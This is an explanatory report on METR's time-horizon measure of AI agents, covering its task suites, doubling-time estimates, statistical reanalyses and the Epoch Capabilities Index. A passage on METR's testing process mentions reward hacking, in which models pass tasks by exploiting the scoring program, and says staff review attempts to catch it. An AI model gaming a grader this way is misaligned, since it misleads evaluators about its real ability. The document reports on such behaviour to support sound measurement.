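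Ord returned to the question in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, using another researcher's analysis that allowed the risk of failure to change during a task. The risk fell for AI systems as well as for people, so Ord gave up the idea that it was constant for AI. But it fell faster for people. The number describing the shape of this decline is about 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for AI systems, and the AI number has hardly changed as AI has improved. If a person and an AI system both had a two-hour horizon, the person would have a 20% chance of completing a 20-hour task and the AI 6%. On a 12-minute task, the AI would have an 84% chance and the person 74%.

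Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human shape, because its 50% horizon was so long while its 80% horizon was only average. The analysis instead gave it a shape like that of other AI systems, which he says puzzles him. METR's standard success curve, however, gives Opus 4.5 almost the same slope as people. Both formulas fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether the success rate of the best AI of late 2025 still declined faster than people's did.

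### The same problem and the same number of hours

RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems in METR's suite, allows a comparison that avoids the circularity. People and AI systems work on the same problem for the same number of hours and are scored on how far they get, so the comparison doesn't depend on how long the problem takes to complete.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* summarizes the 2024 results, in which the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the AI systems. The ratio of human to AI scores thus grew eightfold as the time available grew 16-fold, which means people made much better use of the extra hours.

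AI has improved a great deal since then. Kwa and colleagues found that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached RE-Bench's eight-hour human pass mark in 11% of attempts. OpenAI's o3, released six months later, reached it in 40%.

*Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* quotes results Anthropic published from a hiring test in which engineers try to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 got the program down to 1,790 cycles in a casual session, about as good as the best human result in two hours. With two hours in a setup designed to use more computation, it reached 1,579. The older Claude Opus 4 needed many hours to reach 2,164.

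AI systems can now use extra time to improve their results, at least when a program can measure every attempt. But the published results don't include people who worked on the test for 32 hours, so it's unclear whether the human advantage at long time budgets has disappeared or just starts later.

### The argument for an unlimited horizon

Many people would find it absurd to give a competent engineer a horizon of an hour and a half. If her job is bigger, she takes longer. She checks her work, learns what she doesn't know and fixes her mistakes, so there is no particular task length beyond which she can't cope. Kwa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). If an AGI can do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon is infinite. For horizons to become infinite, they must at some point grow faster than exponentially.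 A system with an infinite horizon might still fail at tasks that people can't do.

This conclusion is largely a matter of definition. A task has a human time only if some person can finish it, so an AI that matches the best person on every task will pass every task on the scale and have an infinite horizon. An AI that matches METR's average baseliner, failures included, has a horizon of an hour and a half. The horizon of a "human-level" AI therefore depends on which people we compare it with.

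The best evidence that checking and repairing can stop failures from piling up comes from software that is easy to test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems that write tests, find their errors and keep improving the result. Several AIs can write separate sets of tests, so a single bad decision rarely ruins the project. Redwood thinks that horizons on such tasks are already growing faster than exponentially, but that poor judgment and difficulty in recognizing mistakes still hold AI back on many other tasks.

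Learning could have an equally large effect. After six months on METR's repository, a contractor would presumably close much of the gap with the maintainers. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as their forecasting milestone partly because new hires often start to be useful after about a month. An AI that could complete month-long tasks might also be able to pick up context as an employee does.

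One objection to the intuition that people can handle any length of work is that human time combines the number of steps in a task with the difficulty of each step. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that the intuition is about the number of steps. Someone who can write a hundred routine reports may never prove a hard theorem, even in ten years. METR keeps repetitive work out of its long tasks, so the intuition is weakest for those tasks.

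A second objection is that people rarely do long projects alone. METR observes in its January 2026 note on limitations that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves collaboration. It asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without any feedback. METR has no tasks in which an AI works back and forth with a person, so its data can't show which meaning is right.

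Supervision could make a large difference to whether a worker completes a long project. Suppose she has a 10% chance each month of making a mistake that will ruin the project unless someone catches it. Working alone, she completes a three-year project about 2% of the time. If a manager catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, she completes it about 70% of the time with the same ability. Long projects also change direction when a customer wants something new or an early result disappoints, so the finished work may be quite different from what anyone asked for at the start.

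These objections don't rule out an AI with an unlimited horizon. Copies of an AI could review each other's work, much as colleagues do. But most of the human examples that make the idea intuitive involve people working in organizations, and METR's scale measures individuals.

### What forecasters do with it

Forecasts are very sensitive to the assumed acceleration in horizon growth. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 95% as long, this happens after 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, it never happens. The curves still look similar at first, since going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 18 months at 90% and 23 months with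 no acceleration.

The forecasting group AI Futures has a setting of this kind in its model. METR notes that changing it can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to guide the choice. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton started a discussion about how much weight a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's data deserves. A forecaster whose team uses such a curve replied that their reasons were mainly conceptual. The team's original forecast gave equal weight to exponential and faster-than-exponential growth.

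The doubling time has since shortened, from about seven months in METR's original study to about 3.6 months in Faisal's account of the November 2026 update. We would expect this if horizons were heading for infinity, but a single switch to a faster exponential would also fit the data so far.

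## Tests on software and research tasks

Nearly all the doubling times quoted so far come from a single series of measurements, which METR began in March 2025 and has twice moved to a new set of tasks. The series runs from GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, to GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model with a horizon of about a working week. Horizons have clearly grown over the long run, but their current growth rate and the horizon of any one model are much less certain, because those estimates depend on a few dozen long tasks.

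### The tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, drawn from the same three collections. Its make-up appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

| Collection | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
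| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Find and fix a bug in a simulation's input files (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers |

The task lengths correspond loosely to parts of a programmer's job. A task under a minute tests a piece of knowledge that engineers use at work. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest jobs that are worth something on their own take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects.

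METR wrote the very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, which fail almost all longer tasks. These short tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks, which suggests that the two collections differ in more than length. METR concedes that some easy benchmarks outside software are of higher quality, but argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

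A rough calculation using only GPT-2, released in February 2019, and o3, released in April 2025, supports this. A two-second horizon for GPT-2 implies a doubling every 6.3 months, while half a second implies 5.4 months and three seconds implies 6.7 months. Kwa and colleagues also left out the short tasks and found that horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than in their main trend since 2019.

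Before a full test, METR tries each new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The model then makes six independent attempts at every task in the main suite, with limits on time and how much text it can process.

METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff must check for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people then decide whether to change the score. A horizon therefore depends partly on human judgment about which passes count, even when scoring is automatic.

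### Growth from 2019 to early 2026

To estimate a growth rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. If the logarithms are base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and its inverse is the doubling time. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. OpenAI's o3 was further above the line than would be likely by chance (p = 0.006), an early hint that growth had sped up.

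The researchers also read through failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1, from a year later, did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1 passed more tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. But it fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation for the growth, which is that newer models adapt to their mistakes, reason better and use tools more reliably.

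When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it measured 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
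| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The figures for the original suite have also changed slightly, since Kwa and colleagues had put o3 at 110 minutes. METR's website lists GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is also an original-suite figure. GPT-5's figure on the newer suite is 3 hours 34 minutes.

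The growth rate depends on where the line starts:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196 days in the right-hand column combines their horizons from the old suite with newer models' horizons from the new one. Both suites show faster growth in the later years. METR had data from only six models when it first raised this possibility in March 2025, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. The post treats the January figures as confirmation, though they were based mostly on the same tasks.

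### How precise one horizon is

METR's first 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. To produce such an interval, METR samples at random from its task suite, with repeats allowed, drawing first families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the success curve to the sample and records the horizon. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

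A wide interval therefore means that the horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to build. One of the measure's main authors wrote in METR's January note on limitations that they had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Such intervals are narrow enough to separate models whose horizons are far apart. On the newer suite, the interval for the first GPT-4 ends at 6.9 minutes and the interval for GPT-5 starts at 117 minutes. The order of o3 and Claude Opus 4 is much less certain, because their horizons are 121 and 101 minutes and their intervals mostly overlap.

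Overlapping confidence intervals somewhat overstate the doubt about whether two models differ, because an unusually easy task suite would raise both models' scores. Such shared errors are also why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend line more than any single point on it.

But close rankings can still change when the tasks do. The later GPT-4's horizon was 57% longer than the first version's on the original suite, but is 3% longer on Time Horizon 1.1. A change of software also narrowed the gap between two Claude models. In 2026 METR moved from its own testing program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same original tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's under Vivaria and 1.6 times under Inspect.

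Horizon estimates are typically off by up to a factor of two in each direction, so a fourfold difference between two models is fairly reliable. If the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows fourfold in about seven months. The chart is therefore useful for comparing this year's leading model with last year's, but unreliable for ranking competing models released in the same month.

### What changed when METR swapped tasks

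For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also changed the description or the human completion time of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. METR had left the new tasks out of the original paper only because they hadn't yet passed its quality checks.

These changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend line became steeper. GPT-5 came out 29 months after the first GPT-4. For the same two models, the growth in horizon amounts to a doubling every 6.2 months on the original suite and every 4.9 months on the new one.

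The new software accounts for only a small part of this. METR ran o3 on the new tasks with each program and got horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but adds that this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks were in the original suite. Replacing about a third of the suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth, so a difference of that size between two versions of the chart is not enough to conclude that AI progress has sped up.

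### Running out of long tasks

A success curve locates the 50% horizon well when there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it. As models improve, the horizon moves toward the long end of the suite, where there are few tasks and the model passes many of them. When the suite is this close to saturation, it still shows that the model is very capable, but a handful of failures determine whether the estimated horizon is 8 hours or 40. The underlying reason, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

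Time Horizon 1.1 helped for a while. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four every time.

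In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could build the tasks to measure it.

METR's March analysis shows how much a few tasks mattered by then. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 had improved dramatically on Opus 4.5:

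| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at problems that require improving a measurable result, and RE-Bench consists of such problems. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's five hours with the public tasks included and about 1.4 times without them, and both are reasonable ways to measure the model.

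Errors in task length matter more at the top of the scale. METR estimates that four out of five of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true human time. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose length someone overestimated. To test the effect, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so badly overestimated tasks are not the main reason for the long horizons. Choices about how to fit the curve also matter more near the top. One correction in March shortened recent horizons by up to 20%.

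In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned about measurements above 16 hours, the range forecasters most wanted to know about.

The series also has gaps because METR measures only some models. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a time horizon. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If the chart omits a model that would have set a new high, that horizon appears to have been reached later than it was.

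### The November 2026 update

The longest tasks in METR's new suite take people about 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with 30 hours in the old suite. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, so long tasks still lack measured times. The update also includes work that is costly or hard to verify, on which models do worse.

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. At the central figure, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. At the ends of the interval, they grow about 52 times or about 5.5 times. Even with this wide range, the original estimate of seven months is well outside the interval, so horizons for this kind of work have almost certainly grown faster than the original trend.

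A single change to a faster rate around 2024 would account for both the update's figure and METR's two earlier ones. METR had found doubling times of 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024 and 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, and both lie inside the new interval. The update is therefore not evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

Growth hasn't slowed either. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that it would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The post attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it took up a sizable share. As of November 2026, the central estimate is still tenfold growth per year.

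The published figures for individual models are rougher. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports a working week, or around 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. Cotra had given that level a one-in-five chance in January, but it is well short of her later guess of 100 hours.

If the best horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours about seven months later, in mid-2027. The interval for the doubling time puts the date between spring and autumn of that year. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is only 20 hours, the date would be less than four months later. Kwa and colleagues, extending the older trend, had expected this milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

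By the same arithmetic, the best horizon would reach 200 hours, the length of the new suite's longest tasks, about a month after it reached 167. Estimates would probably become unreliable well before that, as they did on the old suite. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, even though the old suite's longest task was two and a half times that horizon.

### Tasks that a program can grade

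Developers train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, using the same kind of pass-or-fail signal that METR uses to test them. METR acknowledges in its January note that this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. To avoid the problem completely, METR would need tasks more realistic than those AI companies build for training, and the companies have far more money to spend on them.

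Keeping METR's tasks private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't prevent a developer from training the model on similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's data held only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could have trained its model on similar problems. A company could also have done this unintentionally, because its customers pay for help with much the same work.

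The post shows that gaming was possible but does not prove that anyone did it. Training of this kind also would not make the horizons false. A model that has practiced speeding up programs is better at it, and an employer who needs that work done will benefit. The horizon would mislead only someone who used it to predict performance on work that nobody had trained the model to do.

METR's choice of tasks could also introduce bias. Like most benchmark makers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Work that seems likely to take models longer to master is less likely to be included, however common it is in ordinary jobs. If developers and METR have similar ideas about what AI will be able to do next, models will improve faster on METR's tasks than on a random sample of professional work of the same length.

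The size of these effects is unknown. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't reveal it, because each new task would also need a program to grade it. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Its example is choosing a new research direction, where it may take months to tell whether the choice was good.

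## Statistical reanalysis: does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's formula treats a task's human time as its difficulty for AI. Several researchers have checked this by estimating difficulty from which AI systems passed which tasks. A task that only the newest models pass is harder for AI than one that GPT-4 also passes, however long each takes people. The estimates agree well with human time across METR's whole suite, whose tasks take people from one second to 30 hours, but human time predicts difficulty poorly in one stretch near the middle of that range.

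### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item-response theory starts from a grid with a row for each test-taker, a column for each question, and a pass or fail in each cell. Every test-taker gets an ability and every question a difficulty. In the simplest version, known as the Rasch model, the two combine like this:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

An AI system with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of passing a task with a difficulty of 2 and a 73% chance of passing one with a difficulty of 1. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted chances match the grid as closely as possible. A task that only strong systems pass gets a high difficulty, and the calculation doesn't use human time. Chess ratings use the same equation, with an opponent's strength in place of a task's difficulty, as Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and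 capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

The resulting numbers have no natural unit. They also have no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. A common extension gives each question its own slope, called its discrimination. METR's standard success curve instead gives each AI system its own slope and treats all tasks with the same human time as equally hard.

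### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian applied item-response theory to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They modelled the difficulty of each task as a sum:

AI difficulty = f(human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is a curve that all AI systems share, and it can bend but can't slope downward. If METR's formula is right, f is a straight line when we plot human time on a logarithmic scale. The family effect makes a group of similar tasks harder or easier than we would expect from their length, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The fitting procedure alternates between using the current curve to update the difficulty estimates and using those estimates to update the curve.

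Overall, human time strongly predicted difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line below 2 minutes and above 30 minutes, but nearly flat in between. On average, a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

All the tasks in the flat stretch come from HCAST, so a change from one METR task collection to another can't explain it. The flatness may be partly due to the time people spend reading instructions and submitting answers, which lengthens a short task on METR's scale without necessarily making it harder for AI.

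A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian checked how well theirs predicted results that weren't used to fit it. They repeatedly held back about a fifth of the 79 task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. The differences for most individual AI systems could be due to chance, so the evidence for the curve comes from all 26 systems together. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the straight and curved fits are nearly the same.

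*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty for the 170 tasks in METR's original suite and found that a straight line in the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Difficulty could still be flat between 2 and 30 minutes, because that range covers less than a quarter of the suite's logarithmic range and a line can fit well overall even if it is wrong there.

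### Equal ratios, unequal gains

Take three invented AI systems with 50% horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, each ten times the one before. With the slope from the earlier example, b = 0.6, a straight line makes each tenfold step worth 2 units of log-odds. Suppose instead that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is worth only 0.5 and the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is worth 3.5. The chances of success are then:

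| Task length | System with 3-minute horizon | System with 30-minute horizon | System with 5-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 62% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 38% | 50% | 97% |
| 5 hours | 2% | 3% | 50% |

Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes adds only 12 percentage points to the success rate on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and almost nothing on 5-hour tasks. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, adds 47 points on both 30-minute and 5-hour tasks.

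The systems rank in the same order in every row. Changing the curve's shape can't alter that order, as long as all the systems share the curve and longer tasks are never easier on average. The example therefore undermines claims about how much AI has improved, but not about which system is better.

A flat stretch also turns small errors in estimated ability into large errors in the horizon. If we overestimated the weakest system's ability by 0.5, we would report a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 3.

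### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that decide whether a scale anchored to human time has construct validity, meaning that it captures what people take it to capture:

| Question | Nguyen and Fithian's treatment |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real work we care about? | Assumed |
| Do one ability per system and one difficulty per task describe the results well? | Assumed |
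| Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and is the measurement good enough? | Assumed |
| Does human time predict AI difficulty? | Tested: strongly overall, weakly from 2 to 30 minutes |
| Is the relation the same all along the scale, so that equal steps are equal gains? | Tested: no, because of the flat stretch |

The timing experiments described earlier cast doubt on the assumption about human time, since the time a maintainer and a contractor take on the same job can differ by a factor of 16. Predictions based on human time can also fail completely on other kinds of work, and researchers have found weak fits for video and office tasks.

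The positive result may not extend to longer tasks either. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay nearly straight beyond 30 hours. If the curve flattened again, horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in AI. If it steepened, progress would seem to stall. This is now a practical concern because METR's suite includes tasks of about 200 hours.

### Hours or equal steps

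Nguyen and Fithian's fit also gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on hours. They shifted and rescaled these scores to line up with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis, and the two sets of points almost coincided (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched the ability scores more closely than they matched the horizons refitted with the curved relation. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on its task suite, with an axis labelled in hours.

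Lewis found something similar with a much simpler method. He compared the logarithm of each model's horizon with the share of METR's tasks it passes. The relation was close to a straight line, and the horizon roughly doubled with each extra 6 percentage points. When every model attempts every task, the total score contains nearly all the information about ability, so METR's more elaborate calculation can't add much.

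Anyone who accepts the bend in the curve has to choose between two scales. Equal ratios between METR's published horizons correspond fairly well to equal gains in ability score, but the figures between 2 and 30 minutes may not be the task lengths at which a system succeeds half the time. The refitted horizons estimate those lengths better, but equal ratios between them no longer correspond to equal gains in ability score.

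Lewis raises another objection that applies to both. The time people need may grow exponentially as a task becomes harder for them, which the log-normal spread of completion times makes plausible. If so, when AI improves by the same amount each year, the human time for the tasks it can complete will grow exponentially, and the shape of METR's chart will reflect how people work as much as how AI improves. He adds that if hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes to Opus 4.6 at 719 would be larger than all the progress before it.

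That is a good argument against treating capability as proportional to hours, but it matters less to an employer who pays by the hour and wants to know which jobs an AI can take on.

### How the fitted curve moves recent horizons

Nguyen and Fithian's correction hardly changes the estimates for the newest models, but other modelling choices do. In its March 2026 note, METR said that its fitting software had mistakenly included a strong penalty on steep slopes until 3 March. Such penalties, called regularization, are meant to keep a fit from following noise too closely, but this one was strong enough to distort the results.

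The penalty made every success curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of the tasks are well below its 50% horizon. A shallower curve through those data falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. The mistake raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It tended to lower weak models' horizons, so it also made growth look slightly too fast.

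Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The standard curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a few seconds, so such a failure makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. The version that best predicted results on held-out task families gives all AI systems the same slope. Curves with the same slope never cross, so models rank the same at every success threshold. The 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no separate information about a model.

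For Opus 4.6, the choice of method makes a large difference:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope, corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 51 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

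To make the correction, METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and projected the trend back to a suite with no errors. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Still, the standard curve and the common slope give horizons more than three hours apart before the correction and only 13 minutes apart after it, which suggests that errors in task length cause much of the difference.

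All the figures in the table lie within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which has a lower bound of 5.3 hours, but most of the reasonable alternatives shorten the horizon. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. It also calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for AI.

### Tasks of the same length

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much difficulty for AI varies among tasks that take humans the same time. He fitted a straight line between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty, then measured how far individual tasks fell from it. One standard deviation was equivalent to multiplying human time by 4.7. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than the line predicts is as hard for AI as a typical task of nearly five hours. At two standard deviations,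 it is as hard as a typical task of more than 20 hours.

Some of this spread must come from errors in the human times rather than from real differences in difficulty. METR's March note implies that a time from a single attempt is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and a researcher's estimate by about 2.9. If every task had the larger error, and the errors were independent of difficulty, removing them would still leave a spread of about a factor of 3. Human time is therefore useful for predicting AI's average performance over many tasks, but poor for predicting its performance on a single task.

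Moss thought that this spread made METR's 80% horizons far too long. Suppose an AI passes three tasks of the same length 95%, 80% and 20% of the time. Its success rate on the middle task is 80%, but its average over all three is only 65%. The tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%. Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

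A METR researcher replied that METR's curve uses attempts on all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss agreed that he had wrongly described METR's figure as applying to a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty. These objections cast doubt on Moss's tenfold correction, but not on the existence of a spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

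His other main finding is that four different curves for the rise in ability over time fitted METR's data about equally well up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. One was a steady exponential in horizons, two sped up and one levelled off. Projected forward, the steady exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 and the fastest curve reached it in December 2029, while the one that levels off almost never reached even a month. The later doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues counts against levelling off, but doesn't settle which of the other three is right.

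### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does without human time altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which applies item-response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

log-odds of score = slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's discrimination is the slope of the curve relating score to capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

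Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that link them. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because the index does not measure tasks in human hours, it can cover mathematics, vision and general knowledge as well as coding, and nobody has to pay engineers to spend a week on a task. When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one. But a score of 155 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, while a time horizon of two hours describes a kind of job, though its meaning still depends on which jobs and whose hours were measured. The index also depends partly on results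 that developers choose to publish, and a model that is excellent in one specialty can get a low score.

The capability score developed by Ho and colleagues agrees fairly well with METR's horizons. They found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched.

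Liu and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both. They estimated difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, then used METR's timed tasks to convert it into hours. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the recorded human times, though the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation. Their method gave a doubling time of about six months without any new human timings. However, if the relation between time and difficulty is curved, or differs between kinds of work, the error carries over to every benchmark they convert.

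Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this spacing comes from the particular S-shaped curve in the formula. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. The models' order is much more reliable, since a model's ECI score and its rank on the index have a correlation of about 0.97.

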